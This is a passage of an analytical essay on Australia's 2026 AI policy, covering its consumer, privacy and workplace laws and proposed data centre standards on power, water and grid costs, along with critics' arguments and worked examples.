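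Other academics disagreed about the speech but mostly agreed that enforcement was missing. In the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026), the computer scientist Eduardo Velloso said the nearly 100 sets of AI ethics principles that organisations produced around 2018 and 2019 "didn't have any teeth". His colleague Rebecca Johnson thought the speech was strong but also wanted enforceable requirements and consequences when systems fail.

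Fan Yang, a researcher at Melbourne Law School, was harsher in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*. She thought the speech relied more on the promises of multinational companies than on enforceable measures. She compared AI with gig work, where digital platforms lengthened hours and made jobs less secure while Australia was slow to regulate. She expects AI to follow the same pattern unless protections come before the harm.

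Kate Chaney, the independent MP for the Perth seat of Curtin, has the longest list of demands, with 18 recommendations in her *AI Discussion Paper*. She writes that Australia has done "remarkably little to prepare". The policies she gives as examples include action on deepfakes and on unhealthy relationships between children and chatbots, and a tax on AI companies so that the public shares in the gains. She accepts that nobody knows how powerful AI will become, and treats this as the reason to start now, since overseas companies will otherwise make the decisions. Each of her example policies could pass as a separate law, so she disagrees with the government as much about pace as about method.

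The unions have moved closest to the government. Since 2024 the ACTU has asked for legislated protections and a regulator with real powers, and on 10 November Albanese promised both. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* praised him for it but argued that workers' rights must also deal with "harmful deployment" by companies that use AI to cut jobs or intensify work. Its example was Qantas, which had announced 850 job cuts that day. A general AI law would probably not have saved those jobs. The 2024 guardrails would have required testing, disclosure and human oversight, but an employer can do all of that and still make people redundant. A limit on AI-driven redundancies would have to come from workplace law.

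The Greens senator David Shoebridge also wanted an independent regulator "with real statutory powers", Rintoul reported, and thought the Office of AI would become another target for lobbyists. Environmental groups complained that binding rules for data centres would come too late.

The Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the Senate committee that recommended a single AI Act in November 2024, but he told Middleton that he had learned a great deal since then and no longer thought a single law was the best option. Middleton reports that the government has two reasons for not wanting one Act: it would take too long, and it could leave gaps in existing laws. Gaps could arise because an Act has to define the AI it covers, and a company whose product falls just outside the definition could argue that Parliament meant to leave it unregulated. The Act can reduce that risk by stating that other laws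 continue to apply.

Ayres shares Charlton's worry that an Act would soon be out of date. He told *Four Corners* he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act written in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, let alone 2030. But one of the laws he would rely on instead is the Privacy Act. Ed Santow of the Human Technology Institute, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News that it was largely drafted before the internet.

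### The government's reply: separate laws for separate harms

*Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (Chaney, 2026) summarises how Charlton, a few days before the July speech, divided AI safety into everyday harms from the growing use of AI and frontier risks from the most advanced systems. The safety conditions in the standards target frontier risks. For everyday harms, the government relies on other laws, including the five programmes that six ministers grouped as AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July.

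Fraser called them "mostly old policy initiatives" that the government had neglected for months or years. He was largely right about their age, but two of them progressed quickly after he wrote.

Parliament passed the **digital duty of care** into law on 25 November 2026. The government had committed to it in late 2024 and announced its model on 8 September 2026, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). It introduced the bill in October. Online services will have to assess their risks in writing every year, reduce the risks from harmful content, and protect under-18s from pornography and from material on suicide and eating disorders, Smalley reports. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the services covered, along with social media, games and apps.

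The October bill proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The day before the final vote, *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026), from the American network ABC News, put the maximum at 5% of global revenue, which would be billions of dollars for the biggest companies.

This law is the government's best answer to its critics, because it deals with a serious harm, it covers AI, and ministers got it through Parliament in a few months once they had a model to follow. In July, Fraser had seen it as a "possible bright spot" because he hoped a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm might apply to AI in many settings. But the duty Parliament passed concerns "seriously harmful material and conduct" on online services, according to Telecompaper's summary. It should apply to a chatbot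 that discusses suicide with a teenager, but probably not to a supermarket's monitoring system or a bank's credit model.

Only one of the two parts of privacy reform is law. It requires organisations to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies where software makes a decision that could seriously affect a person, or does a substantial share of the work of making one. The privacy regulator reads this broadly. As Neely explains, an organisation can't avoid the duty by having a person review the software's output.

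The other part is the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026, which the government released as an exposure draft, a text for public comment that gives nobody any rights. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* page, the bill aims to strengthen protection of personal information, including against risks from AI and from wearable devices such as smart glasses. Comments were open for less than three weeks, from 31 August to 18 September, although the department had already received about 900 submissions over several years of earlier consultation. The department described the bill as "subject to further consideration by government".

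Updating the privacy law may matter more for everyday uses of AI than any of the government's other measures. Santow called the current law "dangerously out of date" and said that updating it was probably the biggest step towards stopping companies from using people's information against them. His view supports the government's method, since he would start with an existing law that applies across most of the economy. It also reflects poorly on how slowly the government has acted, because the Attorney-General had promised to consult on these reforms as far back as 2024.

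**Workplace AI** is still under discussion. The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, met informally with unions and employers for more than a year, and in April 2026 the government turned the meetings into a formal forum. Rowland and colleagues list AI safety at work as one of the forum's five agreed priorities but propose no rule and give no date. The forum can produce a binding rule only if the government legislates or the parties write one into workplace agreements, and employers are reluctant. Andrew McKellar of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told Middleton that business wasn't against standards but was wary of them becoming "a real constraint".

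The government has also set no date for its plan to reform **automated decisions by federal agencies**. The plan follows Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The royal commission into the scheme recommended reform in July 2023. Three years later, ministers were promising to "develop a framework". The framework will apply only to federal agencies. Most policing is done by state forces, which are also outside the federal Privacy Act, so a person whom state police wrongly identify with AI would have to rely on state law. A national AI Act might not solve this either, because the Constitution limits how far the Commonwealth can direct state governments.

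**Consumer law** is under review, also with no date set. Fraser found the review hard to reconcile with the Treasury's conclusion, only nine months earlier, that existing consumer law was basically fit for AI.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job at a large private company on 11 December 2026, the day after the new disclosure duty starts. A screening tool scores her application below the cut-off, and she gets a standard rejection email. The table shows what she would get under each rule.

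| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination law | In force | A right to complain if the tool disadvantaged her because of, for example, her sex, race, age or disability |
| Privacy Act: access and correction | In force | A right to ask for the personal information the employer holds about her, and to have errors corrected |
| Privacy Act: automated decisions | Starts on 10 December 2026 | A general statement in the employer's privacy policy |
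| Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill | Exposure draft; comments closed on 18 September 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Digital duty of care | Passed on 25 November 2026 | Probably nothing, since her complaint is about a lost job and not about harmful material online |
| Workplace AI forum | Talks, with no date for a rule | Nothing yet, and she isn't an employee of the company |
| Framework for federal agencies | Planned, with no date | Nothing, because the employer is private |
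| Consumer law | In force and under review | Nothing, because she bought nothing from the employer |
| Australian Standards for AI | Bill expected in early 2027 | Nothing, even if the tool runs on a model trained in Australia |

Her first problem is finding out that software was involved. The new duty helps, and the company can't avoid it by having a recruiter glance at the rankings. But a privacy policy is general, so she can learn from it that the company uses a program in hiring decisions, but not that the program rejected her or why. If she had applied to a small firm, she might not have learned even that, because the Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less.

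She could then ask for her own data. This might reveal the score, though the Act lets an organisation withhold evaluations that come from a commercially sensitive decision-making process. If the tool had misread her forklift licence, she could ask the company to correct the record, but the Act would not require the company to reconsider her application.

Discrimination law is her strongest option. If the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, it could be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the requirement was reasonable, because more women than men take years off to raise children. She could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which would try to settle the dispute, and go to court if that failed. To win, she would need to show that the tool disadvantaged women in general, which requires figures that the company and its software supplier hold. A court can order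 them to produce documents, but few people would sue over one warehouse job to find out whether they have a case.

Now suppose the tool scored the wording of her answers badly, but didn't treat women differently or get any facts wrong. None of the rules in the table would entitle her to reasons or to have a person look at her application.

Private employers have never had a general duty to give reasons, and a human recruiter could also have rejected her without explanation, so AI has not removed any right she had. The argument for giving her a new right is that many employers can buy the same tool. A recruiter with odd preferences would keep her out of one job, but a flawed tool could shut her out of most of the warehouses in her city, and she would have no way of knowing.

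The abandoned guardrails would have partly filled the gap. If the law had classed hiring software as high-risk, the company would have had to tell her that it used AI and give her a way to challenge the result. But Parliament could give job applicants the same rights with a short amendment to privacy or employment law, so her case is better evidence for a new right than for a general AI Act. An Act would do more for people whose problems nobody has drafted an amendment for, such as the supermarket worker, because they would not have to wait for the responsible minister to act.

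In his comments for the University of Sydney, Velloso said that human oversight of AI decisions "sounds great, but does not scale", which would be a problem under either kind of law. A recruiter with an afternoon to review a thousand ranked applications will probably approve the ranking. A right to human review would do little for the applicant unless the law also specified how much time and information the reviewer must have, and gave them the power to overrule the software.

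## The case that the standards ask too much

The federal opposition and the main business groups say the standards could cost too much, delay construction and give the federal government too much control. Few of them reject national rules outright, but they disagree about what those rules should be.

### The opposition's position

Angus Taylor began criticising the plan before hearing the speech. He told reporters on 15 July that Albanese's "first reaction is just create more bureaucracy", according to FBC News. Taylor thought the government should first make sure Australia had access to the best AI for cyber defence.

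His colleagues were less hostile to the rules themselves. Andrew Bragg, the Coalition's housing spokesman, said four days later that the opposition would not block laws on data centres' power and water. In Michael West Media's *Energy red tape could ‘stall AI data centre boom’* (2026), he called it "a nice concept" to make data centres put more energy into the grid than they take out, but warned that approvals would take eight years if the government used the main federal environment law. He gave no source for the figure, and the government had not yet decided who would check compliance.

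Queensland and the Northern Territory resisted a plan that favoured renewables over gas. The Liberal MP Dan Tehan objected to that preference too, and said in *Albanese and Bowen rolled over renewables-only data centre plan* that states should be "empowered, not punished" for choosing their own energy sources. The Coalition instead proposes more power of every kind. A May speech on the Liberal Party website cites the market operator's estimate that data centres' annual consumption could rise from about 5 to 25 terawatt-hours over the decade. The government could use the same estimate to argue that data centres should bring their own supply.

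Andrew Hastie, the shadow minister for industry and sovereign capability, gave a broader speech in September that did not mention the standards (Hastie, 2026, *Speech*). He blamed taxes, energy prices and "red/green & woke tape" for holding back private companies, and said he was exploring how Australia could build its own AI lab. His main example was the US Commerce Department's suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, which cut off Australian users, including Hastie. So the Coalition has attacked the government's approach on several grounds without promising to vote against the bill.

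### Would the money go elsewhere?

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told a Senate inquiry that "one-size-fits all rules would drive investment offshore", according to Michael West Media's *Blanket bans on AI could cause ‘data centre panic’* (2026). The chamber wanted each state to be free to use the energy it has, and praised the approach of Queensland and the Northern Territory.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large employers, also warned that investment would flow to other countries, but for a different reason. In its submission to the September consultation, quoted in The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026), the council attributed this risk to the lack of a "clear and nationally consistent regulatory environment". The government's own case for the standards is similar. The two groups can't both get what they want, because rules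 that vary with each state's energy supply are not nationally consistent.

Matt Kean chairs the Climate Change Authority, a government advisory body. In The Queenslander's *Australia should 'roll out red carpet' for data centres* (2026), he says Australia, Europe and the Middle East are competing for a "wall of capital", and fears that Australian regulation is already a barrier. He wants less red and green tape, but also clear rules on water and renewable energy.

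Charlton estimates that about 15 cents of each dollar paid to a frontier AI company cover electricity and buildings, with electricity making up about 5 of those cents. A rule that raised power costs by a fifth would therefore add about one cent, which alone is unlikely to send Anthropic or Amazon abroad. It would matter more to a company that rents out data centre space, because the extra cent would come out of those 15 cents unless the tenant agreed to pay it.

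Delay could cost data centres much more than higher electricity prices would. They spend far more on computing hardware than on electricity, and chips lose value while they sit unpowered. John Oh, a commodities analyst at the Commonwealth Bank, told clients that data centres and renewable projects take different lengths of time to develop, so demand might rise before the new generation is ready. If the law made a data centre wait for its wind farm to start running, a country with spare gas power would look attractive. If the law required only a signed contract with the wind farm, the delay would be much shorter.

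### What has happened to investment since July

Shares in the data centre operator NextDC fell 41.7% on 21 October. *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company had cut its revenue forecast and put new developments and land purchases on hold. It blamed community opposition and delays to grid upgrades. Jemena, the network company that supplies NextDC's M3 site in Melbourne, had suspended work on power lines because of local opposition and a lack of council consent.

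*居民抗议卡住供电，“澳洲版CoreWeave”暴跌45%！AI基建交付担忧蔓延*, a report by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, describes residents blocking construction vehicles with their cars and filling in trenches workers had dug. It also says Goldman Sachs had warned eight days before the share price fell that NextDC might be more than A$1 billion short of funding.

Firmus, another Australian operator, cancelled its share market listing on 9 October after investors reportedly worried about its debt and its lack of a construction record. AirTrunk postponed a listing in Singapore during a sell-off of AI shares. The standards were not among the reported reasons, and they would not apply to an existing site such as M3 anyway.

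The NextDC episode also undermines the claim in the Business Council's submission that developers already engage communities and councils "early enough to inform planning". In November, NextDC said it would avoid sites near homes and consult neighbours earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026). A legal duty to consult might have cost the company less than the protests did, though residents may still oppose high-voltage lines in their street after being consulted.

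Investment totals are harder to interpret. *Albanese delivers strong speech* (Shilovsky, 2026) gives the sums that Amazon and Microsoft had committed before the standards, and *Australia is changing course on AI* (Kuang) reports a possible investment by Anthropic.

| When | Who | Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 July 2026 | Amazon | A$20 billion | Data centres, over four years | Shilovsky |
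| Before 15 July 2026 | Microsoft | A$25 billion | Committed spending | Shilovsky |
| Before 15 July 2026 | Anthropic | A$21.6 billion | Investment discussed in return for clarity on copyright | Kuang |
| Reported 19 July 2026 | Westpac | More than A$155 billion | Estimate of Australia's data centre pipeline | Michael West Media |
| October 2026 | Goldman Sachs | A$50–65 billion | Forecast capital spending in Australia and New Zealand | 张 |
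| October 2026 | Matt Kean | A$120 billion | Data centre investment in Australia's pipeline | The Queenslander |
| October 2026 | NextDC | A$750 million less | Cut to its planned capital spending | Ganglani |

The two pipeline figures don't show that Australia lost A$35 billion between July and October. Westpac and Kean may have counted different projects over different periods, and a pipeline includes plans that nobody will build. Amazon and Microsoft made their commitments under voluntary expectations or none, so those sums aren't evidence of how companies respond to binding duties.

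Companies that leave Australia may not find it easier to build data centres elsewhere. Community opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 American data centre projects, worth about US$198 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that 张 cites. In a speech before the standards were announced, Charlton said legislators in at least eleven American states had introduced bills to pause or ban new data centres. These examples are less useful for comparing Australia with the Middle East, where developers may face neither community opposition nor such bills.

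The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that the standards are driving investment away, but it can't rule the claim out. Parliament doesn't have a bill to consider yet, and a company that chooses to invest in Malaysia instead of Australia has no reason to announce it.

A related worry is that Australia could fall out of step with its trading partners. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that the consultancy Venture Insights saw dangers in taxing and regulating global platforms very differently from other countries. But American diplomats' formal objection in September was to parts of the online safety bill, not to the standards.

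### Why data centres and not smelters?

An aluminium smelter runs day and night and can use as much power as a large data centre, but the standards would not make the owner of a new smelter underwrite new generation. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry's call for source-neutral energy decisions "across the economy" implies that both should face the same rules. On this view, a megawatt places the same demand on the grid whichever of them uses it, so a law that makes only data centres pay for new supply favours one industry over another.

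Ayres answered this objection before July, while the expectations were still voluntary. He said the Boyne smelter in Queensland, which uses a tenth of the state's electricity, was underwriting new generation and transmission through 25-year power purchase agreements, with A$7.5 billion of investment. "These are very similar principles," he said. The principles were similar then, but the comparison is weaker now because Boyne signed contracts to secure its own supply, whereas a data centre developer would have a legal duty and might not get approval without meeting it.

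The speed of growth is a better reason to treat data centres differently. In its June 2026 *Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee*, the employers' association Australian Industry Group says developers had formally asked to connect at least 5.4 gigawatts of new data centres to the main grid. Networks regarded perhaps another 5 gigawatts as serious, and more speculative projects added at least 10 more. The group "strongly supports" data centres but warns that growth on this scale could price out existing industrial users such as smelters.

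This justifies asking more of new users than of existing ones, but not asking more of a new data centre than of a new hydrogen plant with the same demand, since both would strain the grid equally. The government could remove the inconsistency by applying the energy duties to every new connection above a certain size. It would then have to decide whether to put that cost on new factories, which is probably why critics of the standards don't often ask for this change.

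### Another office and another set of conditions

Taylor directed his complaint about bureaucracy at the Office of AI, where it is weakest. The office only coordinates policy and can't refuse a project or fine a company.

The complaint is stronger against the standards themselves. The Queenslander reports that the proposed national standard would preserve the authority of the states and territories, so its conditions would add to existing approvals. The Business Council wants state and council planning processes to continue, with no separate Commonwealth process, and a "single front door" to coordinate the assessments. Its plan wouldn't abolish any existing body either, and someone would have to do the coordinating, but a developer would deal with one contact instead of several.

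The Business Council's plan and the government's are compatible if the states write the national conditions into their own approvals. Political support grew in August, when National Cabinet, the meeting of the Prime Minister with state and territory leaders, backed the plan to legislate. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) described this as a shared commitment by nine governments. But the saving depends on all nine applying the same conditions in the same way, and Queensland and the Northern Territory had already asked for different treatment on energy.

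Any exemptions for them would also change the argument about investment, because a company that objected to paying for renewables could build in Queensland instead of leaving the country. But it could also play the states off against each other, which Albanese had said national rules would prevent.

The promise of a safety regulator in November gave critics a stronger example. A regulator with legal powers would join the eSafety Commissioner, the privacy regulator and the AI Safety Institute, unless the government merged some of them. The idea has support beyond the government. Hastie said the Coalition had worked with Labor to set up Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among the committee's more than 40 recommendations. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee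 backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also backed more data centre investment and national standards on energy and water.

### The Productivity Commission's warning

The Productivity Commission helped persuade the government against the mandatory guardrails, so its support for the standards carries some weight. The Commission's Stephen King called Albanese's speech a landmark. In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, King (2026) said a national approach to data centres made sense because differences between state rules too often hold back investment. He agreed that the public should not pay for data centres' electricity and water infrastructure. He also called putting an Office of AI at the centre of government "common sense", almost the opposite of Taylor's view, and saw no need for "an expensive, duplicative Aussie-AI model".

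King wanted the standards to be "targeted and proportionate" because rules meant to solve every policy problem could deter investment. He urged ministers to resist "nice-to-have conditions on investment", but didn't say which conditions he meant. He also thought it naïve to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in a single set of laws.

Of the September proposals, paying for a grid connection or a water pipe clearly passes King's test, because the data centre itself creates that cost. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's proposed conditions on skills, local research and support for creative workers may be worthwhile, but they don't repair damage caused by a particular building, and they look much more like the requirements King objected to. Charlton hoped these conditions would win Australia a larger share of AI spending, so the government can't follow King's advice fully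 without giving up part of its strategy.

### Does certainty attract capital?

The government replies that clear rules and faster approvals will make up for the conditions. Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, makes the same promise to foreign investors in *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*.

In 2025 the Business Council of Australia's *Accelerating Australia’s AI Agenda* described Australia as "a slow and expensive place to build" and argued that clear, predictable regulation would attract investment. Corrs Chambers Westgarth welcomed a single framework for the certainty it would give investors, but warned that overreaching standards could deter them.

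Companies also seem willing to pay for some of what the standards require. According to Austrade, Amazon has invested an estimated A$2.8 billion in Australian renewable energy since 2020 and announced nine more projects in 2026. Corrs Chambers Westgarth cites an estimate that the data centre sector put about A$3.1 billion into grid infrastructure between 2020 and 2025, with a projection of A$7.2 billion by 2030. These sums suggest that the largest operators can afford the duties. They are weaker evidence about smaller operators, which may find it harder to sign a long contract for a wind farm.

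Austrade goes too far when it says that the world's largest AI companies "are committed to the principles in the proposed standards". It cites Anthropic's memorandum of understanding with the Australian government and OpenAI's with South Australia. As Austrade describes them, these agreements cover investment, research and skills, and neither commits the company to underwrite a power station. Anthropic was more careful in its response to the speech, saying that it respected the announcement and would take its responsibility to meet the new requirements "seriously".

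None of this shows that approvals will become faster, which is what developers want most from the bargain. *AI data centres in Australia*, by the law firm Mallesons, calls power the "primary bottleneck" and a grid connection "the ticket to play". National standards would ease that bottleneck only if they shortened the wait for a connection, and a clear rule about who pays for the connection doesn't get it built any sooner.

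Developers will also have to wait some time for that certainty. In July, White & Case pointed out that clients needed to know what counted as a "large" data centre before committing to a project, and whether the rules would cover expansions of existing sites. The September paper settled the first point by setting a 30-megawatt threshold, but Parliament could still change the terms. The independent senator David Pocock, for example, wants a 5% levy on data centres, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimates would raise A$500 million by 2030. A developer choosing a site before the bill passes has to allow for that possibility too.

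## Would the power and water rules protect households and the grid?

Pocock's levy would raise money from data centres, while the duties on power and water are meant to stop other customers from paying for what data centres need. In its September consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote that large data centres "cannot drive up energy bills for Australian families and businesses" or threaten scarce water. It also wrote that Australia could not forgo the investment.

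The paper groups the proposed duties under five headings: a positive contribution to the energy transition, low water use, no net costs for consumers and communities, meaningful engagement with local people and councils, and training. The reported threshold is 30 megawatts. Much of the detail on power comes from a separate process. In May 2026, Australia's energy ministers asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the main grid, how to make data centres offset all their demand. Some duties could therefore end up in the electricity rules instead of the AI bill.

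### How data centres could raise other people's bills

Data centres in Sydney already use about 4% of the electricity that the New South Wales grid supplies. A study for the market operator found that this could reach 11% by 2030, according to ESD News' *Australia has set new expectations for AI data centres*. In July, Argus Media reported the operator's forecast that data centres would reach 10% of demand across the main grid by 2050. That forecast already looks low. A month later, the operator forecast that data centres' demand would grow seven-fold within a decade, from about 3% of total demand, according to APGA's *Australian gas to help data centres carry their own load* (2026), a release from the gas pipeline industry. Data centres would then use the equivalent of 21% of today's demand, or about 14% of total demand if the total grew by half. All these forecasts depend on how many of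 the proposed centres get built.

Extra demand can raise household bills through wholesale prices and network charges. The wholesale market pays every generator the price of the most expensive one it needs at that moment, so a data centre that forces another gas plant to start on a winter evening raises the price of all the power sold at the time. Power companies recover the cost of shared lines and substations from all their customers over decades, so households can pay for an upgrade that a data centre caused. A new customer can also lower bills if it helps pay for lines with spare capacity.

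The AEMC (2026) thinks data centres could support investment in renewables because they offer long-term demand. It also warns that badly coordinated growth could strain reliability, raise wholesale prices and emissions, and lead to inefficient network spending. Its chair, Anna Collyer, said in the AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way* (2026) that data centre growth "must not leave other consumers worse off".

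The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, estimates that Australia would need another 3.2 gigawatts of renewable generation and 1.9 gigawatts of batteries by 2035 to contain price rises and avoid extra emissions, ESD News reports. A duty to match all of data centres' new demand could require more. If their annual electricity use rose by 20 terawatt-hours over the decade, as the estimate in the Liberal Party's May speech implies, matching it would take about 6.5 gigawatts of wind farms running at 35% of their capacity.

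### Certificates for new renewable power

Under the AEMC's plan, most data centres would become "net generators" by buying certificates rather than building their own power stations. *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), a summary of the AEMC's advice to ministers, proposes using an existing federal certificate, the Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin, which records one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Each year a data centre would surrender enough certificates to cover the electricity it used the year before, and the Clean Energy Regulator would check that it had. Only certificates from new generators would count, so if there were too few, the price would rise until building another wind or solar farm became worthwhile. A centre with its own solar panels or batteries on site would need fewer certificates.

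This would be more likely to fulfil the net-generator promise than the promise to underwrite new supply. A bank that lends to a wind farm wants to see many years of income, and a data centre that buys certificates one year at a time doesn't provide that. The AEMC points out that companies can bundle certificates with long-term power contracts, as they did under an earlier renewable energy target, but it lists "bankability" among its unresolved questions.

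The rules also need to define "new" renewable power carefully. Sam Markham of the battery company Fluence warned, in PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements*, that a data centre could pass a renewables test by buying certificates from existing solar farms, while adding nothing to the grid's capacity. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) reports that Bowen said in August the certificates would have to represent renewable power that might not otherwise have been built. Yet the AEMC suggested that some certificates could come from projects in the Capacity Investment Scheme, through which the federal government already guarantees revenue for wind, solar and storage. Many of those projects would go ahead without a data centre, so a centre that bought their certificates might save taxpayers some money but wouldn't add any power.

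The AEMC also left open what share of its demand a data centre would have to offset. It suggested that the share could change over time and that each state might set its own. Albanese promised that data centres would put in at least as much energy as they took out, so a state that chose 50% would require only half of the minimum he promised.

Timing is another difficulty because a data centre may be ready before its wind farm is. The AEMC raised the option of temporarily accepting certificates from existing generators. In October, Williamson (2026) reported in *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* that this kind of delay could add A$40 billion to power bills, and that data centres should bear the cost. The increase depends on how long the delay lasts and how many centres connect in the meantime. Certificates bought later can't undo it because households will already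 have paid the higher prices.

### An illustrative 100-megawatt centre

Suppose a data centre has a capacity of 100 megawatts and runs at 80% of it on average. The figures in this example are illustrative. The centre draws 80 megawatts on average and uses about 701 gigawatt-hours a year (80 megawatts × 8,760 hours), so it needs about 701,000 certificates. To generate as much electricity, a wind farm that produces 35% of its maximum on average would need a capacity of about 229 megawatts (80 ÷ 0.35), and a solar farm that produces 25% would need 320 megawatts (80 ÷ 0.25).

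Suppose the operator chooses solar:

| Time | Solar farm's output | Data centre's use | Effect on the rest of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny midday | about 270 MW | 80 MW | 190 MW of extra supply |
| Overcast midday | about 80 MW | 80 MW | none |
| 9 pm | 0 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW of extra demand |

Over a year the surpluses cancel out the shortfalls, so the centre counts as a net generator. But at 9 pm other power stations have to supply all 80 megawatts, and the midday surplus comes when Australia often has more solar power than it can use. A wind farm would do better at night, though on a still evening it might produce only 10 megawatts, leaving other generators to supply the remaining 70.

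Firming supplies power when the solar farm produces too little. To carry the centre through 14 hours without sun, a battery would have to deliver 1,120 megawatt-hours (80 × 14). If the battery lost 15% of the energy that passed through it, the solar farm would have to grow from 320 to about 353 megawatts. Even then, the battery would hold only one night's supply. If cloud halved the original solar farm's output for three days, the centre would be short of about 2,900 megawatt-hours, more than two and a half times what the battery holds. The operator would need a much bigger battery, hydro power or a gas plant, or would have to shut the centre down. Gas keeps coming up in the dispute over fuel because a plant that runs for a few days a year can be cheaper than a battery big enough to cover those days.

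The AEMC would deal with part of this by splitting the certificates by time of day. A centre would owe a separate number of certificates for peak hours, off-peak hours and perhaps a period in between. If the peak ran from 5 pm to 9 pm, the centre in the example would need about 117,000 certificates from power generated in those four hours. A solar farm could supply only some of them, so the operator would also have to buy wind power or solar power stored in a battery. But the operator would still count its certificates only once a year, so a run of windy evenings in August could make up for a still one in June.

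### Firm contracts and the power to switch centres off

The AEMC proposed a separate duty to address the still evening in June. A new data centre would have to show the Australian Energy Regulator that its load was covered by "firm" contracts, which are backed by supply that is available when the grid needs it. Some of these contracts would have to be with new plants. A contract with a wind farm would count for only a small part of the farm's capacity. The AEMC has not proposed a percentage, but if the regulator credited wind at 10%, the 229-megawatt wind farm would cover 23 of the centre's 80 megawatts. The operator would have to cover the other 57 with batteries, hydro, gas or an ability to use less power.

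A data centre without enough firm supply would face financial penalties, and it would lose power early during load shedding, when the market operator disconnects customers because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Households would then lose power later, or not at all.

Bowen took up the idea in October. Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* that the minister had proposed changes to the electricity market rules that could force data centres to power down to help keep the grid stable. This would protect households more directly than any certificate, because it would apply when the grid is short of power. It would also give operators a good reason to sign firm contracts, since an unplanned shutdown could cost them far more than a fine.

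But a change proposed in October 2026 might take effect only between late 2028 and late 2029, because the AEMC expected the rule-making to take 12 to 18 months and preparation by the market bodies another 12 to 18. It advised against applying the changes retroactively. The rule also wouldn't cover Western Australia or the Northern Territory, which are not part of the main grid. If ministers changed only the rules and not the law behind them, states might be able to opt out of the contract duty. Penalties would stay at their existing levels, which the AEMC thought might be inadequate.

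The duty to cut demand when the grid is short of power is a milder version of the same idea. Albanese and colleagues presented it as an obligation in July. The AEMC preferred to leave most of it voluntary and to reward flexible centres with a faster grid connection, because data centres vary widely in what they can switch off. A company can pause the training of a model for an hour with little loss beyond the delay, but a centre that processes card payments can't. The Climate Council (2026), an environmental group, wants flexible demand to be compulsory and backed by renewable power.

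Under the AEMC's plan, large centres would still have to register with the market operator, which might order them to cut demand in an emergency. Mallesons asks whether the centres' operators would respond by running diesel generators or batteries on site. Either would relieve the grid, but diesel would pollute the surrounding suburb. The AEMC suggested that the regulator could give little or no credit to emergency generators that take no part in the market.

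### Who pays for the wires

New customers commonly pay for the line that joins them to the grid. The dispute is over who pays for upgrades to the shared network beyond that line. Bowen sent the AEMC two requests to change the rules, and Mallesons' *Who pays for the grid?* explains that they identify seven gaps. The most important gap for households concerns data centres that connect to a local distribution network. Under the proposed change, these data centres would have to pay for any high-voltage transmission upgrade that their demand makes necessary or brings forward.

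Another change deals with data centres that close early or never reach their planned size. If a network company spends A$100 million on lines for a data centre that shuts after five years, its other customers could be left paying the remaining cost. Under Bowen's proposals, the data centre would probably have to provide a bank guarantee or pay in advance, and the network company could not shift the loss to consumers. Network companies would also have to publish the size, site and status of data centres that want to connect, which should make it easier to tell serious projects from speculative ones.

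Bowen's proposals were a long way from taking effect. The AEMC (2026) received one of the requests on 22 July and still listed it as pending in August. Its standard process takes six to twelve months once it begins. Mallesons expects some network companies to apply parts of the changes before they take effect.

On 5 August, New South Wales introduced its own bill, which would let its energy minister control grid access for connections of 5 megawatts or more. A 20-megawatt data centre could therefore fall outside the national standards but still be subject to the state's rules. MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026) notes that the bill would allow the state to depart from the national rules on network pricing and access.

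The state government also proposed an upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt and an entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper* (2026). The 100-megawatt centre in the example would pay a fee of A$20 million and post a bond of A$3 million. A flat fee is easy to administer, but it protects households only where it covers the cost of the upgrade. It might undercharge a developer who needs an expensive new substation and overcharge one who chose a site with spare capacity.

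Controlling data centres' connection to the grid may be the best way to enforce all the power duties. Mansour and colleagues expect governments to make compliance a condition of the agreement that lets a data centre use the transmission network, and the New South Wales transmission company has already adopted a similar policy. A developer can't ignore that condition, because a data centre can't run without power. For continuing duties, such as surrendering certificates, the agreement would also have to let the network company reduce supply after a breach.

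### The dispute over fuel

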